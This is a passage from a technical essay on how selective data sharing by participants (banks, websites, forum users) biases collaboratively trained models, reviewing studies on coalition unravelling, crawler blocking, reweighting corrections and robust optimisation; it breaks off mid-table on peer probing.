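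The cycle in this second example comes from a common shortcut, choosing the weights with the previous model's losses, so the example is better evidence against that shortcut than against robust optimisation itself. Robust optimisation, as Jin, Xie and colleagues define it, solves for the model and the worst-case weights together. With their numbers, that would give an estimate of 0 in the first round, where both groups have equal losses and equal sizes, and the loop would stay there.

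### Why validation looks good throughout

Learners normally check a model on validation data, examples they set aside before training. If these come from the pool, they have the same gaps as the training data. Suppose the learner in the fraud example starts with a fair sample and then retrains as before. It could test each model on held-out data from the same round or on the next batch the banks send.

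| Model's estimate of fraud | Loss on held-out pooled data | Loss on the next batch | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.2375 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 (settled) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The results of both tests improve every round while the model gets worse. By the end the two results match exactly, which most engineers would take as a sign of a healthy system.

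Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn about repayment only from the people they accept. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the applicants it had accepted. When tested on accepted applicants, the model seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was about 21% on a representative sample of new applicants. Testing on accepted applicants can also mislead a lender about which model to choose. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found very little correlation between models' performance on accepted applicants and their performance in production.

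Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Estimates based on ordinary accepted borrowers typically missed a model's true AUROC by 0.12. Reweighting those borrowers to resemble all applicants didn't help; the typical error was 0.13. A method that also used rejected applicants' features and predictions of whether they would have repaid cut the error to 0.01. The lender could use this method because it had the applications of everyone it turned down. A learner may not be able to, since it may not know that a withheld case exists.

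The most direct check is an audit sample. Each bank would draw cases at random from everything it has, before deciding what to share, and the learner would use them only for testing. A small sample could be enough. With 100 flagged transactions, the estimated fraud rate would usually fall between 40% and 60%, far from the settled model's 20%. But a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a kind of fraud that makes up 1% of the total, so the banks could sample each kind separately. They would also have to include cases with embarrassing or commercially sensitive outcomes, which are probably the ones they most want to leave out.

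If banks won't release more records, they could still report how many fraud cases of each type they have. In the earlier example, where both banks withheld half their forged invoices, invoices made up 25% of the pool but 40% of all fraud. Counts from each bank would reveal that gap. They wouldn't reveal selection within a category, for example if a bank shared only the invoices the model already classifies correctly.

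Banks could also test the common model themselves. In Vijayan and Low's framework, each bank already scores the model on data it didn't share, so some of the missing information exists but never reaches the learner. Those scores come after noise and fine-tuning, and they depend on which partition the bank sent. For a cleaner measure, every bank could test the same unaltered model on a random sample of its whole batch and report the average loss. Weighting these averages by batch size would give an estimate of the full-population risk without moving any records, as long as the banks report honestly. Separate averages for each kind of fraud would show where the errors are.

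Finally, the learner could test for feedback by deploying a different model and seeing whether the pool changes. But if the banks withhold half their invoices whatever the model does, the pool will look the same under every model the learner tries.

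## When do participants stop sharing?

A learner can audit only the banks that still take part. Participants may leave because the model works badly for them, as the smaller groups in the previous section did. A bank may also leave because the other banks' data are worse than its own, or because a better shared model would help a competitor.

### Why the banks with the best data leave first

George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 in the market for second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. Capitaine and colleagues show in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* that a group of data owners can collapse for a similar reason.

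In their model, the quality of bank $j$'s data is the most by which those data can misstate any model's risk on the global distribution:

$$d_j = \max_{\theta}\,\lvert \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, P_j) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, G)\rvert$$

Each bank $j$ has a quality gap $d_j$, which is smaller when its data is better. A bank can train alone or join the coalition, and either way it judges a model by an upper bound on its error. This bound is a constant plus twice the sum of a quality gap and a sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The quality gap is the bank's own if it trains alone and the contributors' average if it joins. Banks also pay for every sample they collect. The learner wants the best total outcome for the banks but can't pay them, so it can only choose how much data to ask each one for.

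If the learner knew every bank's gap, all the banks would join, but the learner would take data only from those with the smallest gaps. It would ask each of those banks for the most data it would supply before preferring to train alone. For example, with eight almost equally good banks and a sampling error that falls with the square root of the sample size, about two banks would supply all the data, each collecting roughly twice as much as it would alone.

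The trouble starts when the gaps are private and the learner has to ask for them. A bank with good data has less to gain from the pool, so the learner can demand less from it. Every contributor therefore wants to claim a small gap. If bank $j$ claims $\tilde d_j$, the paper's formulas imply that its gain from joining, after the cost of its data, is

$$2\left[(d_j - \tilde d_j) - \text{average of } (d_k - \tilde d_k)\right]$$

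in units of error, where the average covers all contributors and weights them by how much they send. A bank comes out ahead only if it exaggerates more than the average contributor, which can't be true of every bank. When they all claim the smallest possible gap, each bank's gain is twice the difference between its true gap and the average one. That is negative for any bank whose data are better than average.

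Suppose the learner asks four banks for data. Their gaps are 1%, 2%, 4% and 9%, but they all claim a gap of 1%. In each round, the bank that loses the most drops out. The last four columns show each bank's gain from joining, in percentage points.

| Banks left | Average gap | 1% bank | 2% bank | 4% bank | 9% bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4% | −6 | −4 | 0 | +10 |
| Three | 5% | – | −6 | −2 | +8 |
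| Two | 6.5% | – | – | −5 | +5 |
| One | 9% | – | – | – | 0 |

The 4% bank had no reason to leave at first, but it loses 5 points once the two better banks have left. By Capitaine and colleagues' theorem, if no bank wants to change its own decision, the coalition is either empty or contains only the bank with the worst data. The theorem doesn't describe the order in which the banks leave here.

Whether the collapse is complete depends on how much data the learner demands. Here, the learner's scheme leaves honest contributors no better off than they would be alone, so even slight exaggeration by others drives them out. If the learner asked for less data and every gain in the first row were 7 points higher, all four banks would stay.

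The quality measure is also a poor fit for banks with different kinds of fraud. The guarantee averages the sizes of the banks' gaps, so opposite biases never cancel. One bank with mostly card fraud and another with mostly forged invoices would each have a large gap, even if their combined data matched the global distribution exactly.

### Checking quality instead of asking about it

Payments could restore honesty. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard scheme from economics, charges or pays each participant according to its effect on the others, but it would have to pay some banks. Capitaine and colleagues rule out such payments and instead use probabilistic verification, which checks quality on a small sample.

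1. The learner asks every bank that joins for a few random cases.
2. It estimates the bank's gap by comparing these cases with a reference sample from the global distribution.
3. It decides how much more data to request. In doing so, it shifts the estimates in the bank's favour by the margin of error, so that an unlucky estimate doesn't drive the bank away.

For yes-or-no labels, the learner makes the comparison in the second step by flipping the labels of the bank's cases, adding the reference sample and training a classifier on both. If the two samples follow the same pattern, no classifier can fit both the original and the flipped labels, so the classifier's error rates on the two parts add up to about 1. The further the total falls below 1, the larger the gap between the samples.

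With high probability, no single bank then gains by leaving while the others stay. This doesn't rule out other outcomes, such as all the banks staying out because each expects the others to. Several banks might also gain by leaving together.

The assumptions are harder to meet under selective sharing, because a learner with a good reference sample would already have much of the data that participants are holding back. The sample also has to be large. With 10,000 reference cases, four banks and 95% confidence, the standard bound for classification leaves an uncertainty of about 1.7 percentage points from the reference sample alone, which is more than the difference between the two best banks in the table. The check also fails if a bank can choose which cases to send for it.

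### When the other participants are competitors

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use a market model in which all data are equally good. Two firms each choose a quantity $q_i$ to sell. The first firm's price is $1 - q_1 - s\,q_2$, where $s$ measures how similar the products are. At $s = 0$ the firms don't compete, and near 1 their products are almost interchangeable. A better prediction model lowers a firm's cost per unit, which with $n$ training cases is

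$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{r}}$$

A higher $r$ means an easier task, because the firm needs fewer cases to get close to the lowest possible cost. The firms pool all their data if both expect higher profits from doing so, and otherwise share nothing.

Pooling lowers both firms' costs. A firm's profit rises when its own cost falls, but if the products are similar, it drops when the rival's cost falls. At the market equilibrium, the first firm gains from pooling if

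$$c(n_1) - c(n_1+n_2) \;>\; \frac{s}{2}\,\big[c(n_2) - c(n_1+n_2)\big]$$

so its own saving must exceed $s/2$ times the rival's saving. The firm with less data always passes this test because it saves more. The larger firm passes only if the rival brings enough data. The table shows how much the rival needs, as a percentage of the larger firm's data.

| Products | Easier task ($r = 1$) | Harder task ($r = 0.5$) |
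|---|---|---|
| Similar ($s = 0.8$) | 63% | 58% |
| Different ($s = 0.2$) | 32% | 26% |

A stronger rival takes fewer of the firm's customers when their products differ more. When the task is harder, even a firm with plenty of data still benefits from more. Price competition is fiercer than competition over quantities and makes firms more reluctant to share. If the firms set prices rather than quantities, the 63% in the table rises to 77%.

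Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the firms bargain over how much to share. The smaller firm then shares all its data, while a much larger one shares almost none. With $s = 0.8$ and an easy task, a firm with 10,000 cases would share about 13 of them in exchange for all 1,000 of its rival's. In simulations with three and four firms, coalitions were again smaller when products were more similar or the task was easier.

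Only the ratio of the two datasets matters in this test, so a partnership could end because one bank's data grew faster than the other's. The model doesn't predict which cases a bank would withhold, because it assumes both banks draw their data from the same distribution.

### Rewards for the kinds of data a pool lacks

A learner can also design rewards around particular kinds of data. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* considers participants, such as cancer registries serving different countries, that fit a linear model together but each care about their own cases. Each participant's utility is the logarithm of the information the pool gives about its own cases, minus $c$ for every sample it collects.

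If everyone receives the same model, free-riding can be severe. A participant contributes nothing if another covers the same kinds of case at a lower cost. Adding members doesn't increase the total amount of data either. With $d$ parameters and an equal cost $c$ per sample, the group collects $d/c$ samples, the same number that a single participant with access to every kind of case would collect alone.

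The proposed remedy gives each participant a target for each kind of case. The targets produce the most information possible while leaving everyone at least as well off as they would be alone. A participant that falls short by $S$ samples gets a model trained on only a fraction of the pool:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,S}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of independent directions in which the participant's own cases vary. On the logarithmic scale, the lost information is worth exactly $cS$, the amount the participant saved by collecting less. The missing samples would also have improved its model, so it does best by meeting the target. The noise in Vijayan and Low's scheme is not tied to what a participant saves in this way.

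The shortfall $S$ is calculated for each kind of case and then added up, so extra card fraud can't make up for missing invoices. When everyone meets the targets, nobody gets a worse model and the learner trains only once. But the learner has to know each participant's costs and which kinds of case they could supply, and has to hide intermediate models that a participant might keep instead of the degraded one. The targets also count only features, so they can't be used to detect selection within a type of fraud, and neither can simple counts of each type. The only test was a toy simulation with two participants and three kinds of case.

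### Gaming and sudden exits

Participants who can raise their scores with little effort may not bother to improve the model. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls a participant's behaviour gaming if it raises the measured score without making the model better for the population it should serve. The paper links gaming to participation through the rule that a participant joins the next round if its expected gain exceeds a personal threshold. That gain depends on how many others take part, so the participation rate $x_t$ in one round determines the rate in the next, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$.

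Such a map can have a tipping point. For example, $F(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ is an S-shaped curve that leaves a participation rate of 50% unchanged. Participation that starts at 55% climbs to 98% in seven rounds, while participation that starts at 45% falls below 2% in the same time. If the slope of $F$ stays below some constant less than 1, there is no tipping point, for the same reason that weak feedback makes retraining settle. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing rewards and penalties so that one bad round has less effect on the next. The map tracks only how many participants leave, not which data they withdraw.

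Kim and colleagues also claim that a penalty can always be set to deter harmful gaming without deterring useful cooperation, but their proof doesn't establish this. Suppose gaming earns a bank 10 and useful cooperation earns it 1, and audits flag both equally often. Any penalty large enough to stop the gaming would stop the cooperation too.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

The web provides much better public evidence of withdrawal than bank consortia do. Here, AI companies are the learners and websites are the participants. A website's sharing policy is in its robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages they may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl obeyed it.

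*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, using archived copies to track their policies from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI companies and web archives. Restricted sites supplied about 1% of the datasets' text in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. These figures show how much text a new crawl would lose if it obeyed the restrictions, not how much any training set had already lost.

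Later counts depend heavily on which sites are checked and how blocking is defined. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 popular sites in November 2026 and first put the figure at 25.2% too. It then lowered this to 16.8% because it had counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. The standard for these files treats such a refusal as no restriction, although sites that refuse may still not want to share their content.

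Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, reports that the share of websites it serves that GPTBot reached fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year, while more customers blocked crawlers.

Reputable news sites are more likely to withdraw than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites in May 2025 and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar difference for GPTBot alone: 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

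Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for the effect in FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl's archive. The share of text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking may have contributed, but OpenAI didn't announce that sites could block its crawler until August 2023, so the comparison includes three earlier years of other changes. The share of FineWeb that a model scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. That score comes closest to measuring how the data affects the next model, but it rates the text, not a model trained on it. None of these studies compared models trained with and without the missing sites.

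The evidence that the model affects sharing is weaker still. Restrictions rose sharply as soon as OpenAI and Google gave sites a way to refuse their AI crawlers by name, so part of the increase may reflect objections that sites already had. Many publishers also want payment. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking other crawlers. Server load is another motive. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that bot traffic now rivals traffic from human readers. A website could have any of these motives without caring how well the model predicts its kind of text.

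### Questions that people no longer post

Question-and-answer sites offer a more direct test of whether a model changes what people share. Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, is a source of training data, and ChatGPT can answer many of the same questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed over two million Stack Overflow questions posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. They used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before the release and fell to 6.7% three years after it. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% over the whole period.

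The share of easy questions fell mainly in topics that already had many questions on the site, where ChatGPT had probably seen the most training data. People seem to have stopped posting where the model worked well for them, unlike the speakers who abandon a voice assistant because it misunderstands them. New data therefore contain a larger share of cases that are hard for the model. This may help the next model with hard problems, but it also leaves fewer public examples of simple questions about new tools.

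Other causes could account for some of the change. The 54,600 grades come from a single site with no comparison group, although Han and colleagues found no similar shift between topics in 2019–2022. On a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the share of accepted answers written by its most experienced users had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, so the site might well have shrunk without ChatGPT.

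*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counted 4,506 people who answered questions on Stack Overflow only before ChatGPT's release, 2,802 who did so both before and after, and 611 who did so only after. Those who stayed wrote almost as many answers as before (2.75 each, compared with 2.77), so the loss of answers came from people leaving and from a shortage of newcomers. Some turnover is normal on any site, so it is again unclear how much of the loss was due to ChatGPT.

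Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, make the strongest case for caution. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. From December 2021–May 2022 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Communities for idle curiosity were already shrinking at about the same rate before ChatGPT, so the 18.3% fall in their posts is weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

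They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as published ones, including a 25% fall in Stack Overflow activity. That estimate compared Stack Overflow with other websites, so it would include anything else that hurt only Stack Overflow. The Reddit result makes the size of any effect on Stack Overflow uncertain, but it doesn't rule one out, since programming questions are unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot and the main comparison covers only the first six months. The change in the mix of questions is better evidence that the model affects sharing than the fall in their number is.

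Some people withdraw because of how a company uses their work. After Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply data to OpenAI, some users deleted or altered their old posts (*An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, 2025). This kind of withdrawal reduces the existing public archive as well as future contributions.

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting publicly may still be sharing the question, but with only one company. A private account setting can determine whether the question enters a training set, so outsiders can't count these opt-outs the way they can count sites that block crawlers in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that blocking GPTBot may not keep a site's text out of the next model, because the site may still let ChatGPT fetch pages for users, and OpenAI may train on those conversations.

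## Can the learner correct for what participants hold back?

If the learner knew how likely participants were to share each case, it could give more weight to the cases they rarely share. In the two-type loop with $k = 0.5$, retraining settled at an estimate of 15.5% for type B, which makes up 30% of the global distribution. Participants shared B cases at three sevenths of the rate for A cases. Suppose the rates were 0.3 for B and 0.7 for A. The learner would then receive 90 of 300 B cases and 490 of 700 A cases. Weighting each B case by 1/0.3 and each A case by 1/0.7 recovers the original 300 and 700, or 30% and 70%.

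This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Horvitz and Thompson proposed it for surveys in 1952, according to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008). To train a model this way, the learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{shared } z}\frac{\ell(\theta;z)}{a(z)}$$

where $a(z)$ is the chance that a participant shares case $z$, and $N$ counts all cases, shared or not. A case enters the sum with probability $a(z)$ and then counts $1/a(z)$ times, so on average it counts once.

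### What weighting requires

The learner needs the right sharing rates, and in a feedback loop each correction changes them. Once the learner deploys the correct estimate of 0.30, participants share B at 65% of the rate for A instead of 43%. If the learner kept its old weights, its next two estimates would be 0.396 and 0.447, and later ones would continue towards 0.50, which is further from the truth than the estimate it would settle on without weights.

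More training doesn't make up for wrong rates. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, studies federated learning on phones, where a phone has to enrol before it can take part in any round. Its chance of contributing is the chance of enrolling times the chance of being available in that round. Many existing methods correct only for availability, so they still train for the phones that enrolled. Suppose the learner uses $\hat p$ where the true probability is $p$, and $p/\hat p$ differs from 1 by at most $\epsilon_w$. For a $\gamma$-strongly convex loss, Morishita bounds the expected excess risk after $R$ rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

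$$\frac{V}{\gamma R} + h_0\,e^{-cR} + \frac{\epsilon_w^2\,\zeta^2}{\gamma}$$

Here $V$ measures noise, $h_0$ is the excess risk at the start, $c$ is a positive constant and $\zeta$ measures how much the participants' gradients differ. The first two terms vanish with more rounds, but the third does not. In the two-type example, a learner that assumed a rate of 0.4 for B instead of 0.3 would estimate B's share at 24%, however much data it collected.

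No rate can be zero either, because the learner can't reweight cases that it never receives. As Kozodoi and colleagues point out about lending, a reweighted training set still consists of accepted applicants and misses any region where the lender rejected everyone. The correction allows rates close to zero, but they make the learner's estimates less reliable. The table shows this effect on the estimated number of B cases when the true number is 300 and participants decide on each case independently.

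| Sharing rate for B | B cases received, on average | Weight per case | Typical error in the estimated 300 | Chance of receiving none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 3.3 | 26 | Negligible |
| 0.03 | 9 | 33 | 98 | 0.01% |
| 0.003 | 0.9 | 333 | 316 | 41% |

The typical error is the standard deviation, $\sqrt{300(1-a)/a}$. *Models for the Propensity Score that Contemplate the Positivity Assumption* (2017) reanalyses a study of smoking that has the same difficulty. Very few of the younger children smoke, so their estimated probabilities of smoking are close to zero and the weighted estimates can vary widely. *Demystifying Double Robustness* found that weighting had a higher variance than the other methods it compared, even when the model of the probabilities was correct, and that weighting failed when the model was incorrect.

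The variance is much higher when a bank sends a whole partition or none of it, as in Vijayan and Low's framework. If one bank held all 300 B cases in a partition that it shared 30% of the time, the learner's estimate would be 1,000 in the rounds when the bank shared it and zero in the others. But the bank knows its exact sharing probabilities, because the softmax calculates them before every draw. It could send the probability with the data, and the learner could divide by it. Vijayan and Low's framework doesn't have banks report this probability, and a bank would have a reason to understate it, since a smaller probability would give its data more weight.

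### Estimating the rates, or doing without them

If participants don't report their rates, the learner has to infer them from other information. In *FLOSS*, Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025) consider users who can refuse to contribute to federated training. When unhappy users refuse more often, the updates that arrive differ systematically from the missing ones, and adding users doesn't remove the bias. Their system asks users each round how satisfied they are, then uses the answers and details recorded at sign-up to estimate each user's chance of taking part.

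Some users will ignore the satisfaction question too. The method therefore needs a "shadow variable", which is related to satisfaction but has no further effect on participation once satisfaction and the other details are known. Goetze and colleagues suggest that a device's processing power could serve as one. In their simulations of a simple classification task, the corrected model became nearly as accurate as one trained on everyone's data as the number of users grew, while the uncorrected model stayed less accurate.

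The assumption that data affect the decision to share only through satisfaction is doubtful for banks. A bank may be satisfied with the model and still withhold its most revealing fraud cases to protect a competitive edge. The system also corrects only for who takes part, not for which cases a bank chooses to share.

The learner can sometimes use population totals instead of sharing rates. Morishita describes calibration, which chooses weights so that the enrolled participants match known figures for the whole population. If banks reported that they had 300 B cases and 700 A cases, the learner could weight the pool to 30% B without knowing how much of either type they shared. This correction would stay accurate if the sharing rates changed, as long as the banks still shared some B cases.

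In tests on synthetic data, calibration removed much of the error that remained after correcting for availability, but it became unreliable when the totals were noisy enough. The tests favoured the method because the characteristics that determined enrolment also explained much of the variation in clients' data. Matching totals can't fix selection within a category. If participants share only the easy invoices in a category, giving those invoices more weight doesn't add information about the hard ones.

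### The learner's weights in Vijayan and Low's framework

Vijayan and Low give each participant a single weight and learn the weights together with the model. Each round, the learner splits every participant's shared data into a training part and a smaller validation part. It takes gradient steps on the weighted training loss, then scores the new model on each validation part. Let $\bar m_i(\theta)$ be the average score on participant $i$'s validation data. The weights are a softmax of adjustable numbers $\omega_i$, which the learner changes in small steps to reduce

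$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\bar m_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \omega_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting of at most 0.5. The derivative with respect to $\omega_i$ is $\bar m_i(\theta) + \lambda\omega_i$. Setting it to zero gives $\omega_i = -\bar m_i(\theta)/\lambda$, so for a fixed model the weights settle at

$$w_i(\theta) = \frac{e^{-\bar m_i(\theta)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-\bar m_j(\theta)/\lambda}}$$

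When a lower score is better, as with mean squared error, the participant whose shared data the model already fits best gets the largest weight. For example, if the model's loss is 0.1 on North's shared data and 0.3 on South's, North gets 60% of the weight at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 88% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Vijayan and Low want the weights to discourage malicious data, which the model would probably fit badly. But the model would also fit honest data badly if it described an unusual kind of fraud.

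The sigmoid score they give as another example is even stranger. Because the predictor in their formula outputs a probability between 0 and 1, every fraud case scores below 0.5 and every honest case scores at least 0.5, however accurate the predictions are. A bank could gain weight just by sending a higher proportion of fraud.

This weighting can make the model inaccurate even when nobody withholds anything. Suppose two banks of equal size share all their data, every outcome is 0 at one bank and 1 at the other, and the model estimates the average with squared loss. The correct estimate is 0.5. If the first estimate is 0.4 and $\lambda = 0.25$, the bank whose outcomes are 1 gets a weight of 31%, so the next estimate is 0.31. Later estimates fall to 0.18 and 0.07 and settle at about 0.02.

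Near equal weights, a small change in the estimate moves the weights by $1/(2\lambda)$ times as much. Equal weighting is therefore unstable for every $\lambda$ below 0.5, which is nearly the whole range that Vijayan and Low allow. (This calculation solves for the weights and the model in turn. Their algorithm takes small steps instead, but it has the same resting points.)

Better weights still wouldn't correct for a bank's selective sharing, because a bank's weight applies equally to every case it shares. If fraud made up 20% of the data from every bank, it would make up 20% of any weighted pool. When banks differ, a weight can sometimes restore one proportion. In the earlier example, where North and South both withheld half their forged invoices, giving South 91% of the weight would bring forged invoices back to 40% of the pool. But North's cases would then hardly count, and nothing in the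 validation scores would lead the learner to choose 91%.

### The theorem assumes the correction it needs

Vijayan and Low prove that their learner approaches a stationary point of the full-population risk. The proof relies on a condition they call Assumption 3.6, which has two parts. For every model, there must be a unique and bounded set of $\omega_i$ at which the expected derivative of the weight objective is zero. The resulting weights must also satisfy

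$$\nabla\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i(\theta)\,\nabla L_i(\theta)\Big]$$

where $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on the data that participant $i$ shares. The first part is harmless, since the closed form above provides the solution. The second part requires the weighted gradient on the shared data to equal the gradient on the global distribution, for every model. A learner with such weights would already have solved the problem of selective sharing.

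The toy fraud example shows how demanding this is. At the settled estimate of 0.2, the gradient on the global distribution is $2(0.2 - 0.5) = -0.6$, so the estimate should rise. If all banks share alike, the gradient on the shared data is zero whatever weights the learner uses, and the estimate doesn't move. The two gradients agree only at an estimate of 0.8, where the pool happens to contain 50% fraud. For the two banks that share everything, the gradients agree only at 0.5.

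Vijayan and Low note that similar assumptions are common in analyses of this type of algorithm. Among other works, they cite *A Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Optimization Framework with Applications in Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021), whose framework also has an auxiliary variable that makes the gradient right when its value is correct. The framework's main applications are actor-critic methods, in which an "actor" improves a policy while a "critic" estimates how good the policy is. The auxiliary variable is the critic's estimate, and the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next, defines its correct value. The policy's gradient depends on exactly this quantity, so there is good reason to expect a correct estimate to give the right gradient. Vijayan and Low's weights, however, come from scores on shared data, which have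 no such connection to the cases that participants withheld.

Even with the assumption, the theorem leaves an error that more rounds don't remove. After $T$ rounds, for a model $\theta_R$ picked at random from the sequence,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_R, G)\rVert^2 \le O\big(T^{-2/5}\big) + A\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{v_i}\Big]$$

where $v_i$ is the number of validation cases from participant $i$ in a round, and $A$ doesn't depend on $T$. With three banks, ten gradient steps per round, scores and gradients of at most 1 and the most favourable setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, their formula gives $A \approx 7{,}700$. If a fifth of the shared data goes to validation, each bank would have to share about 116,000 cases per round just to bring this term below 1, and the squared gradient can't exceed 1 in any case.

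One reluctant bank can also dominate the sum, because a bank with ten validation cases adds as much as 1,000 banks with 10,000 each. This term reflects only the limited size of the samples. The bound leaves out the bias from selective sharing, because Assumption 3.6 sets that bias to zero.

### Training for the worst mixture

Distributionally robust optimisation, which came up earlier as a fairness method, doesn't estimate what is missing. Hashimoto and colleagues use it to protect groups that might otherwise leave. They minimise the highest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the pool $P$:

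$$\max_{Q\,:\,\chi^2(Q,P)\,\le\, r}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;z)]$$

Here $\chi^2(Q,P)$ is the average over $P$ of $(Q(z)/P(z) - 1)^2$. They set the radius to $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the pool. The allowed distributions then include each group's own distribution, so no group's loss can exceed the worst-case loss. The learner doesn't need to know which cases belong to which group. The radius is larger than necessary. When $\alpha_{\min}$ is 20%, it is 16, but $1/\alpha_{\min} - 1 = 4$ would be enough for the same argument.

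The method is easy to add to ordinary training. The learner picks a threshold $\eta$ and minimises the average of $\max(\ell(\theta;z) - \eta,\, 0)^2$, so cases with a loss below $\eta$ contribute nothing and those with the highest losses count far more than the rest.

Under selective sharing, robust optimisation can return an estimate that is too high or too low. The settled pool of the two-type loop is 15.5% B. If $\alpha_{\min}$ is at most 0.155, robust optimisation with squared loss equalises the losses on A and B and returns 0.50, but the correct estimate is 0.30. In the toy fraud example it also returns 0.50, which happens to be correct there. The method is designed to lower the worst group's loss, which can conflict with lowering the full-population risk. It also can't protect cases that have left the support, since every allowed $Q$ gives them zero probability.

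Robust optimisation may be more useful for keeping groups from leaving. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share of users stays above $\alpha_{\min}$ if it starts above that level, enough newcomers belong to the group, and the group's loss stays low enough in every round. How low the loss must be depends on how users respond to errors, which a learner rarely knows. In their earlier simulation, where ordinary training drove away one of two equal groups, robust optimisation kept accuracy at about 80%.

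They also tested the method with people, on an autocomplete keyboard. The training corpus held 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They used both ordinary and robust training on each of five mixtures of the dialects, which made ten systems. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 1,000 workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, with 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

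Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over many rounds. Robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85 for African-American English, but results for the other dialect were slightly worse. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than with common words.

This experiment recorded real people's reactions, which is rare in work on feedback loops, but no model was retrained on the users who stayed. People who say they would keep using a keyboard also may not do so. The workers typed in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own.

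The outside information here is the lower bound on the smallest group's share. A bank that hides most of its forged invoices also makes that bound hard to know. Corrupted data can also look just like data from a minority that the model serves badly. The filter in Zheng and colleagues' algorithm discards cases with unusual gradients, while robust optimisation would often give the same cases extra weight. A learner can't tell from the losses alone which treatment is right.

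### Asking other models for the missing labels

A learner that lacks examples of a kind of case may be able to learn about it from another model. Narang and colleagues propose a method for this, called peer probing, for the overspecialised learners in their theorem, which fit their own users perfectly and do badly on everyone else. The method has three steps.

1. The learner draws features $x$ from the full population, without outcomes.
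2. It asks one or more other models for their predictions on each $x$ and stores the median prediction as a substitute label.
3. While it trains on its own users, it also takes gradient steps on the stored examples, with a relative weight $p$.

Everything depends on whom the learner asks. Narang and colleagues describe four conditions under which the labels are good enough.

| Condition | What the learner must know | Which models it asks | What must be true of them |
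|---|---|---|---|
| Most models are good | Nothing more | All of them | More than half are close to the best model for everyone |
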